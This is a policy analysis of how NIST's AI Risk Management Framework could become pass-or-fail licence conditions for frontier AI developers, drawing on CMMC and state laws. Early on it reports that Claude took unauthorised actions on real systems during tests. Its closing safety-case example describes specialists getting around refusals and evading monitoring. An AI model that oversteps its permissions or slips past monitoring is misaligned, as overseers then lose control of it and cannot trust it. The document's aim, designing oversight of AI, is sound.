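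Its evidence is also from mid-2024. NIST included only risks for which evidence already existed and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced systems. On biological weapons, it cited research that found language models gave little more help than an ordinary search engine. That was reasonable for guidance on the products of the day, but licensing is meant to deal with capabilities nobody has seen yet. None of the 12 risks is specifically about a model escaping its developer's control, one of the main dangers that worried Anderljung and colleagues. By 2026, Claude had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during tests, so at least part of this risk was no longer speculative.

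### What NIST left out on purpose

The framework sets no risk tolerance. NIST explains that acceptable risk depends heavily on the context and use, that organisations have different priorities and resources, and that tolerances will change as AI systems and social norms do. An error rate that is fine for a film recommendation would be terrible for a drug dose. Organisations should follow any limit that a law or industry rule already sets, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where none exists. NIST adds that a risk management framework may not be readily applicable in some contexts until people work out how to specify tolerances for AI.

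A more technical reason for the lack of a pass mark is that NIST found no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk. Measurements can be too simple, people can game them, and laboratory results may not hold in the real world. Without an agreed measurement, any national pass mark in 2023 would have been somewhat arbitrary. NIST also intended the framework to be a catalogue of outcomes and approaches rather than "one-size-fits-all requirements".

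NIST does not rank risks for its users, because the ranking depends on the system and where it is used, but it says that risks of serious injury or death deserve the most urgent attention. When risks are unacceptable, such as when catastrophic risks are present, it says that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. This is the closest the framework comes to refusing a licence, but it is only advice, and the organisation decides for itself whether its risks are catastrophic.

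There is no certificate for following the framework. NIST gives no specific reason, but a certificate would mean little because its holder could choose which parts to follow and how much risk to accept. As of 2023, NIST had also not yet shown that following the framework makes AI systems safer. It left evaluating the framework's effectiveness, including how to measure improvements in trustworthiness, to future work.

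A legislature can still require people to use the framework. *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), a House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would impose that requirement on federal agencies.

### The revision and the newer documents

NIST had planned a formal review of the framework by 2028, but in July 2025 the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told NIST to revise it "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

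The framework contains less to eliminate than the instruction implies. CSET pointed out in *Trump's Plan for AI* that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. It does not mention climate change by name either, although Measure 2.12 covers assessing the environmental impact of training and managing models. However, the whole Govern 3 category concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The Generative AI Profile discusses misinformation at length, but the instruction names only the framework.

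NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* page links the update to this instruction. In late August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress, so version 1.0 remained the one to use. The instruction would remove some social and environmental concerns without adding a risk tolerance, a threshold or a duty to bring in outside testers. NIST could add these on its own initiative, but a licensing body should not count on it.

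NIST has also been writing more specialised guidance. On 7 April 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. The note only outlines what the profile might contain.

A draft profile on cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile, is further along, with public comments closing in January 2026. It mainly extends NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework, but NIST intends organisations to use it with both that framework and the AI RMF, according to KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026). The profile could help a licensing body write conditions on securing a model against theft, which is a more mature field than judging what the model might do.

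AI agents carry out tasks with some independence. An unofficial reference site, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, expected NIST to adapt its catalogue of security controls to these agents in the second half of 2026, but said NIST had not set a date.

NIST also still prefers to let organisations choose their own measures. In August 2026, it released a draft method for evaluating AI systems, the TEVV-Athlon Framework, and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), the method has four stages and helps organisations build assessments around their own objectives. This may lead to better tests, but it would be hard to compare two licence applicants that had each designed their own.

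Different parts of NIST maintain the framework and test frontier models. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory leads the work on the AI RMF, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* overview page. The Action Plan assigned the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, including weapons and hacking, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Version 1.0 of the framework gives no guidance on what a company should do with a result from CAISI. If CAISI found that Tamarack's model could help someone build a weapon, the framework would still leave Tamarack to compare the finding with its own risk tolerance and decide whether to release the model.

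## Turning the framework into conditions an applicant can pass or fail

Suppose Congress required Tamarack to follow the AI RMF as a condition of its licence and changed nothing else. An official who wanted to refuse the licence would struggle to find grounds, because Tamarack would be the judge of its own compliance. A condition that an applicant can fail needs:

- a duty-holder, meaning the person or company that must comply
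- the evidence they must produce
- a threshold that the evidence must meet
- someone to verify it
- a consequence for falling short.

The aviation rule on emergency lighting has all of these, so the FAA can refuse a certificate to an aircraft whose lights last eight minutes instead of the required ten.

### Holding GPT-4 against the framework

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, which examined how closely the company's safety work matched the new framework. FAS did not suggest that OpenAI had used the framework.

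OpenAI's practices matched the framework fairly well. OpenAI mapped risks by choosing areas for outside experts to probe. More than 50 of these experts, known as red-teamers, then looked for ways the model could fail or cause harm. OpenAI also ran some numerical tests of its own, for example on hate speech. It managed the risks mainly by training the model on people's ratings of its answers. FAS gave no example under Govern.

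But FAS could not tell whether this was enough. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 included a case in which the model complied with a request to write a program that calculated attractiveness from gender and race. The Alignment Research Center, one of the outside testers, called its own testing insufficient. FAS concluded that NIST had not designed the framework to provide metrics for judging whether a developer's practices are adequate. FAS found the framework especially hard to apply to the release decision, because NIST asks whether a system achieves its intended purpose, and even OpenAI did not expect to know everything people would use GPT-4 for.

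FAS considered this flexibility a strength of the framework, but it asked NIST to add metrics and benchmarks and to build voluntary test beds for frontier models. The exercise relied on public documents about a single model, so it is weak evidence of how well OpenAI managed risk. It is better evidence that a licensing official could match Tamarack's activities to NIST's headings and still be unable to decide whether to grant a license.

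### Rewriting the release decision

Manage 1.1 was the subcategory that troubled FAS. According to NIST's Playbook page *Manage*, it calls for determining whether the system achieves its purpose and objectives and "whether its development or deployment should proceed".

The original sentence does not specify who makes the determination. Govern 2.3, in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), gives executive leadership responsibility for such decisions, which at Tamarack means a handful of people. A licence could name the chief executive. It must also specify which company is responsible, since Tamarack rents its computers from one firm and may sell its model to others that build products on it. Tamarack is the sensible choice because it can retrain the model.

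The drafter then has to split "development or deployment" into separate conditions, because before training there is no model to test and officials can only judge forecasts. The drafter must also decide whether the deployment condition covers internal deployment. Anthropic's incidents in testing and internal use are a good reason to include it. A first draft might read: "Before deploying a model internally or to customers, Tamarack's chief executive must decide in writing whether deployment should proceed."

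The chief executive could comply by writing "yes".

The condition therefore needs to specify evidence. In the Playbook, NIST suggests using test results and weighing risks against benefits. It also lists questions that organisations can answer in their records, such as what goals they expect the system to achieve. None of the questions under Manage 1.1 is about what result would have stopped the release.

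Large developers already produce much of the paperwork. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a Deployment Safety Board run jointly with OpenAI. The board reviews models above certain capability thresholds before their first release, along with documents recording how the companies mapped, measured and managed the risks. It reviewed GPT-4 this way. But the thresholds only determine which models the board reviews, so a licensing body could ask for the same documents and still have no pass mark.

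A pass mark has to be based on something more definite than "intended purpose". For example, a model's help with biological weapons is usually measured by uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In a trial, one group of people without specialist training might attempt a set of relevant but harmless laboratory tasks using only the internet, while a similar group also used Tamarack's model. The methods are still developing, and in November 2026 NIST asked for comments on a draft about them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

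Suppose the agency limits uplift to 5 percentage points. In a test with 100 people in each group, 10 succeed with the internet alone and 14 succeed with the internet and the model. The measured uplift of 4 points is under the limit, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −5 to 13 points. Tamarack therefore passes if the rule only requires the measured uplift to be below 5 points, but fails if it has to show that the true uplift is very probably below 5.

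The second rule is much safer, but testing against it is much more expensive because it takes many more participants. Even if the groups did equally well, with a tenth of each succeeding, Tamarack would need about 280 people per group to bring the top of the interval down to 5 points. By comparison, the research organisation RAND used 14 teams of three in a 2023 exercise on biological attacks, according to *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024).

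Two more choices affect how strict the limit is. Testers can leave the model's refusals on, which measures what an ordinary customer gets, or switch them off, which measures what someone might get by stealing the model or getting around its refusals. The agency must also decide whether a model that could cure diseases may carry more risk than one that writes advertisements. NIST's approach of weighing risks against benefits would allow this, but a fixed limit would not.

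With a verifier and a consequence added, the condition might read as follows. The italics mark choices that the framework leaves open.

> *Tamarack's chief executive* must decide in writing whether to deploy a model *inside the company or to customers*. The decision must rest on *a trial of how much the model helps untrained people with tasks relevant to making a biological weapon*, *with the model's refusals switched off*. Deployment may proceed only if *the top of the 95 per cent confidence interval* for uplift is *no higher than 5 percentage points*, *whatever the model's benefits*. *An assessor whom the agency appoints* must supervise the trial and confirm the result. *Deployment without that confirmation is unlawful.*

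These are nine choices for one harm and one kind of decision. NIST helps with the first by pointing to executives, but offers little on the rest. Hacking and loss of control would each need their own trial and limit, and the limit for hacking might have to allow for defenders' use of the model.

### Risk tolerance and outside assessors

Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, has a duty-holder of sorts (the organisation) and some evidence (a document). Tamarack could satisfy it by documenting that it would tolerate any risk. NIST also suggests that organisations regularly review their tolerances and adjust them in response to monitoring and assessment. This is sensible for a company managing its own affairs, but in a licence it would let Tamarack raise its tolerance after a bad test result.

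An enforceable version might read: "Before testing begins, Tamarack must file the highest level of risk it will accept for each listed harm. That level may not exceed the agency's limit, and Tamarack may not raise it without the agency's consent." A company that missed the deadline or exceeded its own figure could not deploy the model. The drafter would still have to choose the harms, the limits and the unit of risk.

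The unit in which a limit is stated causes trouble. Schuett, Koessler and Anderljung (2024) gave NIST an example of a limit in *Response to the RFI related to NIST's assignments*, while NIST was preparing the Generative AI Profile. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, but wrote in their own names. In their example, a developer would deploy a model only if doing so increased the chance of a biological weapons attack on US soil by no more than 0.1 per cent.

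A limit of a 0.1 per cent increase in the chance of an attack could be read in two ways. If the chance were 1 per cent a year, an increase of 0.1 percentage points would take it to 1.1 per cent, while a relative increase of 0.1 per cent would take it to 1.001 per cent. The first reading allows 100 times as much added risk as the second. The example also gives no period and leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all of a company's models together. Ten models that each added 0.1 percentage points could double the risk. The example was only an illustration in a consultation response, but a licence would need to specify all of these details.

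Measure 1.3, on assessors, doesn't work as a condition because "and/or" lets Tamarack use only its own staff. The internal option is easy to miss, and Ee and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), leave it out by quoting the subcategory from "independent assessors" onwards. Replacing "and/or" with "and" would require outside assessors too, but they would only have to be "involved", which might mean an afternoon with the public version of the model.

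Ee and colleagues told NIST that outside assessors need enough access, independence, expertise and resources. A licence could turn these needs into a condition: "An assessor with no financial interest in Tamarack must test each model before deployment. The assessor chooses the methods, may fine-tune the model, has at least 1,000 hours and reports directly to the agency." The agency would not consider an application without the report. The 1,000 hours is also an invented figure. Ee and colleagues say that OpenAI's outside experts on GPT-4 spent 10 to 40 hours each, which is 500 to 2,000 hours for 50 people. At about $100 an hour, they would have been paid $200,000 at most, which is tiny compared with the cost of training.

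The requirements can also conflict. An assessor who relies on Tamarack for money and computing power is less independent of it, so Ee and colleagues suggest governments could provide funding or computing power instead.

### Profiles and certificates

The University of California, Berkeley, has tried to make the framework more specific for the developers that a licence would cover, such as Tamarack. Its *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) adapts the framework and also draws on ISO/IEC 23894, an international guidance standard on managing AI risk. This edition, version 1.1, is the first annual update, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*. In February 2026, a largely overlapping team published a separate 67-page profile for AI agents (described in PPC Land's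 *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, 2026).

The 2023 edition singled out high-priority subcategories. According to Ee and colleagues, these include documenting who is responsible for what (Govern 2.1), estimating the likelihood and size of each impact (Map 5.1), and measuring the most significant risks first (Measure 1.1). A licensing body could start with a shortlist like this, since turning all 72 subcategories into conditions as detailed as the one on biological weapons would take years.

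The Berkeley team did not think voluntary guidance was enough. In *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, they called for standards that include criteria for unacceptable risk, a legal duty on developers to follow those standards, and regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, looks more like a set of licence conditions. It sets out what an organisation "shall" do to run an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which it controls its AI work. The organisation must assess risks and its systems' impacts on people, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certification body then audits the management system and can issue, suspend or withdraw a certificate. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one. NIST's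 website has a crosswalk, a table that matches parts of the AI RMF to parts of the standard, so a company can use much of the same paperwork for both.

The standard therefore supplies a duty-holder, evidence, a verifier and a consequence, but no threshold. The organisation sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, much as it does under Map 1.5. An auditor can fail Tamarack for having no criteria or for ignoring them, but not simply because they are lenient. The certificate also covers the company's management system, not its models, so Tamarack could hold one while releasing a model that no auditor had tested. The certificate would be a reasonable entry requirement for a licence, but it should not replace a decision about the model itself.

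NIST may fill some of the gaps itself. On 9 December, NIST (2026) released a draft successor to the AI RMF for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. SI stands for "super intelligence", which NIST now uses in place of AI. The accompanying diagram keeps the functions Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A law that referred to "Manage 1.1" would now have to specify the version.

### Process or performance

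A process requirement specifies what the developer must do, such as run a test before release, while a performance requirement specifies the result, such as uplift of no more than 5 points. Almost everything in the AI RMF is a process requirement, and the main objection to basing a licence on it is that a developer could meet every requirement with a dangerous model.

Suppose Tamarack's tests show its model would help an amateur make a pathogen. Under Manage 1.3, a company can respond to a risk by accepting it. Tamarack's executives decide the risk is not catastrophic, accept it, record it as a residual risk under Manage 1.4 and release the model. The company's documentation is complete, and it has arguably followed the framework.

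This objection seems right that process requirements cannot be the whole of a licence, but they can still be useful. Tamarack ran the test and recorded the result, and an official with the power to read the file and refuse the release could act on it. Without the process, perhaps nobody would have known the result.

Defenders of process requirements also have a practical argument, since officials can check them now. An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether the chief executive signed the decision before or after the test results arrived. The uplift trial would take hundreds of people, and its result could be out of date once somebody found a better way to use the model. Bank supervisors already check processes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, which covers testing,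 documentation, internal audit and independent challenge, among other subjects. But bank regulators do not rely on process alone, because banks must also hold minimum amounts of capital.

The other objection is that a flexible document loses its value when it becomes mandatory. As long as the framework is voluntary, a company can record honest doubts, or set itself a demanding target and admit that it has not reached it. If officials could punish the company for missing its target, its lawyers would want lower targets and blander records. FAS noted that nothing in the framework stops developers from going beyond the perceived minimum, but if that minimum were law, many could easily end up doing no more than it required.

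This is a strong argument against making the whole framework compulsory, but a much weaker one against rewriting a few subcategories as separate conditions and leaving the rest voluntary. Tamarack could still use the framework to manage problems such as biased answers, while the licence dealt with biological weapons.

Defenders suggest adding the thresholds through profiles, which NIST can revise more easily than Congress can amend a law. So far this remains mostly a possibility. NIST had Schuett and colleagues' advice on risk thresholds before it finished the Generative AI Profile, but it published the profile without numerical thresholds. Profiles are also voluntary, so a threshold in one would bind Tamarack only if a law or a licence required compliance.

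Thresholds may lead developers and regulators to focus on what is easy to measure. Ee and colleagues warn that rigid test methods can quickly become obsolete, and recommend specifying what an evaluation should find out, such as performance on a weapons benchmark, without prescribing how to elicit the capability from the model. This would keep the condition useful for longer but make applicants' results harder to compare.

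Schuett and colleagues recommend combining concrete rules with a limit on estimated risk, as the nuclear industry does. Nuclear plant operators must follow a long list of rules and keep the estimated risk of a radiation leak below 1 in 100,000 per year. For AI, the rules would include limits on test results, which are clear and within the developer's control. But it is hard to know whether obeying the rules makes the risk acceptable, so the developer would also estimate the overall risk and compare it with a limit set in advance.

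Under this approach, Tamarack might pass the uplift trial and still have to hold back its model because poor security made theft likely. The estimate would be much less reliable than a nuclear one, since engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the methods for AI are still under development. One method they suggest is Delphi, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of what the others said and then revise their own. The licence would also have to specify what happens if half the experts' final estimates are above the limit.

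## What happened when laws gave NIST documents legal force

The closest precedent for a licence based on the AI RMF is NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements for companies that keep sensitive government information on their own computers. The Pentagon made the list compulsory for its contractors and let them vouch for their own compliance. It then found that many were not complying and spent years building a system of outside checks. It suspended those checks in July 2026, four months before most of them were due to start.

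### From self-attestation to certification

SP 800-171 sets 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but is not for public release, such as the drawings for an aircraft part. The requirements cover subjects such as staff training and two-factor authentication, and one is to limit unsuccessful attempts to log on.

The Pentagon has required contractors to apply the list since 2016, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. For years, contractors mostly reported on their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that they were not applying the requirements consistently. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial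 Base*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

None of the ten contractors had met the requirement, although it was about five years old by then. Ten is too few to show how common violations were across the industry, but contractors had a reason to overstate their compliance, because admitting a gap could lose them work and inspections were unlikely.

In its defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). It left most of the security requirements alone and changed how contractors had to prove that they met them. A company without the right level of certification can't win the contract. After complaints about the cost and complexity of the first version, the Pentagon simplified the programme and completed the rule in October 2024, with three levels:

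| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Assessment under the 2024 rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company assesses itself every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside organisation assesses the company every three years, or the company assesses itself if the information is not defence-related | Self-assessment only |
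| 3 | The most critical controlled information | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors visit every three years | Suspended |

The Pentagon estimated that about 95 per cent of companies at Level 2 would need an outside assessment rather than a self-assessment, according to Secureframe's *CMMC Phase 2 Preparation*. The assessors would read each company's policies and technical records, interview its staff and test some of its security measures.

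The resulting certificate lasts three years, and the company must reaffirm every year that it still complies. This is stricter than the open-ended certificate in *Certified Safe*. The Pentagon was more lenient about small failures. A company that misses certain Level 2 requirements can receive a conditional status and has 180 days to meet them. A body that licensed AI models might want something similar for paperwork faults, though not for a failed test on biological weapons.

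The Pentagon left most assessments to private organisations, which are paid by the contractors they assess. The Cyber AB, a private accreditation body, authorises these organisations, and each must first pass a government assessment of its own security.

The Pentagon planned to introduce all this in four phases. Self-assessments began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments would follow a year later and Level 3 a year after that, and the programme would cover every relevant contract from November 2028. Even on schedule, the government would have taken 12 years to go from requiring security to checking it across all relevant contracts.

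### The cost and the shortage of assessors

Estimates of the cost of certification depend on what they include. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessors, and the rest would cover the company's own preparation, documents and staff time. The federal Small Business Administration put the total cost of compliance as high as $593,800 (SBA, 2026).

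The gap exists mainly because the Pentagon left out the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, on the grounds that contractors should have met them years earlier. A company that had not done so might have to buy new systems, encrypt its data and hire security staff. The higher figure therefore includes some costs that the company should already have paid. CSIS points out that some critics of CMMC confuse these costs with the cost of CMMC itself.

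SBA also estimated that companies allowed to assess themselves could pay $388,600, about two-thirds as much. So by the estimates of an agency that wanted the outside assessments stopped, most of the cost comes from the security and paperwork, which companies would still need without an outside assessor. The remaining third is still a lot of money for a machine shop with 20 employees, and the shop must spend it before it can bid. This puts a newcomer at a disadvantage to a company that already has a compliant network.

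The burden also spread to companies the rules were not aimed at. Large contractors began asking small suppliers for Level 2 even when the suppliers did not handle controlled information, in case they did later. Something similar could happen with an AI licence if cloud providers or big customers demanded the same paperwork from exempt developers as a licence would require.

Whether there were enough assessors is harder to judge. In December 2025, there were 92 authorised assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors. Months before the deadline, about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 76,600 companies that needed a Level 2 certificate had one, according to Infonaligy's *Only 1,042 of 76,598 Companies Have CMMC Level 2 Certification*. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten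 Davies, concluded that there were too few assessors to finish in time.

But ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck* calculates that assessors could have carried out 1,496 assessments in one month and used about 8 per cent of that capacity. It attributes this to most contractors not being ready for an assessment. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* calls the shortage "essentially a non-issue" and expects 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year ahead of the Pentagon's forecast. Both companies sell help with CMMC, so they had an interest in the programme going ahead.

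ISI's own figure suggests that both sides were partly right. The assessors had plenty of capacity for the companies that had prepared, but far too little for all the companies that were supposed to prepare. At full capacity, 1,496 assessments a month, they would have needed more than four years to reach all 76,600 companies. Certificates last three years, so the first ones would have started to expire before the assessors finished, putting them further behind.

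The Pentagon's answer to a shortage of assessors was to waive the assessment where necessary. In March 2026, GAO objected that frequent waivers could defeat the programme's purpose of verifying what contractors said about themselves. It recommended that the Pentagon plan for outside factors such as a lack of assessors, and the Pentagon agreed.

### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase. Officials had to remove requirements for outside and Level 3 assessments from active contracts and invitations to bid. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026), the Pentagon cited "prohibitive compliance costs", a severe shortage of assessors and complicated timelines. It also wanted more small firms to take up defence work.

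Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, says it will enforce them through self-assessments and some government-led assessments. The inspector general had found a similar arrangement inadequate.

A task force then asked the industry how to reform the programme. Davies said it received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). The respondents chose to reply, and many would have had to pay for an assessment, so the responses are poor evidence on whether the assessments were worthwhile.

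Davies's better argument was that an assessment describes a company's security only on the day it is done. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said, and she wanted continuous checks. But this is at least as much a problem for self-assessment, which contractors at Level 2 do only every three years. The task force seems to have had its own doubts. The SBA Office of Advocacy lists its questions, and one was whether companies' self-assessments had changed their security or were "performed only for compliance purposes".

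By late October, the task force had outlined some short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements* (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Florida assessment firm sued the Pentagon in December. The firm argues that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking when it paused the independent checks.

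Many contractors continued to pursue certification despite the Phase 2 pause. In an annual survey by the security firm Redspin, most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Companies that answer such surveys are probably keener on certification than most.

### How much of this applies to AI

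The evidence against self-attestation applies best to AI. An AI developer has the same reason as a defence contractor to overstate its compliance, and often has more money at stake. It may also be honestly mistaken. A contractor can check whether its staff use two-factor authentication, but Tamarack might report that its model can't help with a cyberattack only because its testers didn't find the right prompt.

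The delays would be worse for AI. Congress asked for a cybersecurity framework in December 2019, and the first widespread outside assessments were due almost seven years later. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the second, from 2020. GAO reports that once the Pentagon adopts a new version, updating the assessors' training and exams could take up to another year. Leading AI developers release several models a year, so a licence tied to one edition of a test could easily be out of date before anyone was qualified to run it.

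The costs and the queue are less worrying for frontier AI. CMMC was meant to reach tens of thousands of companies, most of them small, while a licence for frontier models would cover perhaps a few dozen developers at first. Even $600,000 is a tiny fraction of what those developers spend on training. The lesson about small firms would matter much more if lawmakers greatly lowered the compute threshold. Assessors could still be scarce, because testing a frontier model takes rarer skills than checking a company's password security, and a government would have to create a system to accredit them.

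The most serious flaw in the comparison is that CMMC ran into serious trouble with requirements that are much easier to check than the outcomes in the AI RMF or a model's uplift on biological weapons. To check whether a company limits unsuccessful logins, for example, an assessor can type the wrong password until the account locks. SP 800-171 leaves some details open, such as how many attempts to allow, but two competent assessors would usually reach the same verdict.

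CMMC also had less power than a licence. A manufacturer that fails its assessment loses defence contracts but can still sell to other customers, whereas a developer that is refused a licence can't lawfully release its model. Developers would therefore have more reason to fight a licence than contractors had to fight CMMC. It is not yet clear that CMMC works, because the published figures cover certificates and costs, not whether certified companies lose less data.

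The Pentagon spent years making the rules, then halted the outside assessments with an announcement and a memo. If lawmakers want AI testing to continue when priorities change, they could write the duty to test, and the conditions for suspending it, into the statute.

### State laws that rewarded companies for using the framework

Two states tried giving NIST's AI guidance legal force by offering some legal protection to companies that followed it. This was gentler than licensing because no one had to obtain approval.

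Colorado's AI Act, passed in May 2024, required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. A company using such a system could demonstrate that care through a risk management programme "consistent with" the AI RMF, in the words of Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). If a company complied with the act's duties, there was a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court would assume the company had used such care unless the state proved otherwise. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it otherwise complied with the framework.

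None of this took effect. Legislators postponed the act's start from February 2026 to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department challenged the act in court, and that a federal court stayed enforcement in April. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that had passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to LawFuel.

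The new law focuses on telling people when automated tools influence decisions about them. It drops the duty of care and the risk management programmes, so the AI RMF no longer has a role. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the state removed important safety and testing requirements.

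The repeal is weak evidence about the framework's merits, because the federal government and industry had objected that the whole act was too prescriptive (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). But the repeal meant that no Colorado court ever had to decide what a programme consistent with the AI RMF looks like.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as building a system to encourage people to harm themselves, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another recognised framework.

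Companies can choose which of the profile's suggestions to follow, so it is unclear what substantial compliance would involve. Because the Texas law refers to the "most recent version", it avoids the problem that CMMC has with its outdated edition of SP 800-171. However, this also lets NIST change the meaning of the law without a vote in Texas.

Suppose Tamarack's model breaks one of the Texas rules. Tamarack did not have to file anything or wait for anyone before releasing it. Whether it followed the profile matters only if the attorney general brings a case and Tamarack chooses to raise the point. A company that never expects a case can ignore the profile. Under a licence condition, Tamarack would have to satisfy an official before release, even if nobody complained.

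The three devices also differ in who loses when the evidence doesn't show whether the company took enough care. Under a presumption like Colorado's, the state loses. Under a defence, the company loses because it usually has to prove its point, but by then the model has been on sale for months and the harm may have happened. Under a licence condition, the company also loses, and the model stays unreleased.

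A vague document is therefore less of a problem as the basis for a legal defence than for a licence. A judge deciding whether Tamarack substantially complied can look at one company's records and one alleged violation, and ask which of NIST's suggestions would have helped prevent it. A licensing official has to decide which suggestions matter before anything has gone wrong.

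## The risk assessment an applicant would submit

Tamarack would write the risk assessment, the main document in its application, because it knows its model better than any official. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could come to require a risk assessment before every frontier training run. The assessment would cover the model's expected capabilities and risks, its security and the plans for testing it. Belfield thinks this would add little work, because developers already assess risks when they plan such an expensive project. In time, regulators could refuse permission for a run if they were not satisfied with the assessment. Tamarack would have to revise the assessment before release, when it had a finished model to test.

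### From hazard to remaining risk

The assessment starts with a list of hazards. Most companies track two to four, usually chosen from weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Tamarack should also explain why it left others out and how it looked for hazards that nobody has listed yet.

For each hazard, Tamarack then describes how the model's capabilities could lead to harm. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to choose a pathogen, obtain it, grow it and release it. A model that helps with only one of these steps may add little danger if the others remain hard.

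Next come likelihood and severity. Suppose Tamarack estimates that 20 people a year would try to make a biological weapon with the model's help, and that this help would raise each person's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model would cause 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 extra attacks a year, or one every ten years on average. If an average attack killed 10,000 people, that would be 1,000 expected deaths a year. (All these numbers are invented.)

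Tamarack then lists its safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and protecting the model from theft. If these stopped 90 per cent of would-be attackers, the remaining risk would be an expected 0.01 attacks and 100 deaths a year.

Finally, Tamarack has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It could compare that risk with a fixed limit or with the model's benefits. It could also argue that a rival already sells a similar model, so its own release would make little difference. Several companies' policies allow that last argument, but if every company uses it, standards can fall across the industry without anyone deciding that they should. A licensing body could hold all its applicants to the same limit, but it could not hold developers abroad to it.

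### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear power plants have to produce them. An ordinary risk assessment can pile up test results and leave the reader to work out what they prove, whereas a safety case links each result to a claim. A very short one for Tamarack might look like this:

| Part | Content |
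|---|---|
| Claim | Offering the model on Tamarack's website will not give untrained people significant help in making a biological weapon. |
| Argument | People can reach the model only through the website. There it refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and Tamarack quickly closes the accounts of people who keep trying. |
| Evidence | Thirty specialists spent two weeks trying to get around the refusals and got useful answers to 1 of 200 dangerous questions. Monitoring software flagged 28 of the 30 within a day. A security audit found no way for an outsider to copy the model. |

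An official can look for weak points in this argument. Two of the specialists evaded the monitoring, and a million customers may find tricks in a year that 30 people missed in two weeks. The whole argument also fails if someone steals the model, so it depends heavily on one security audit.

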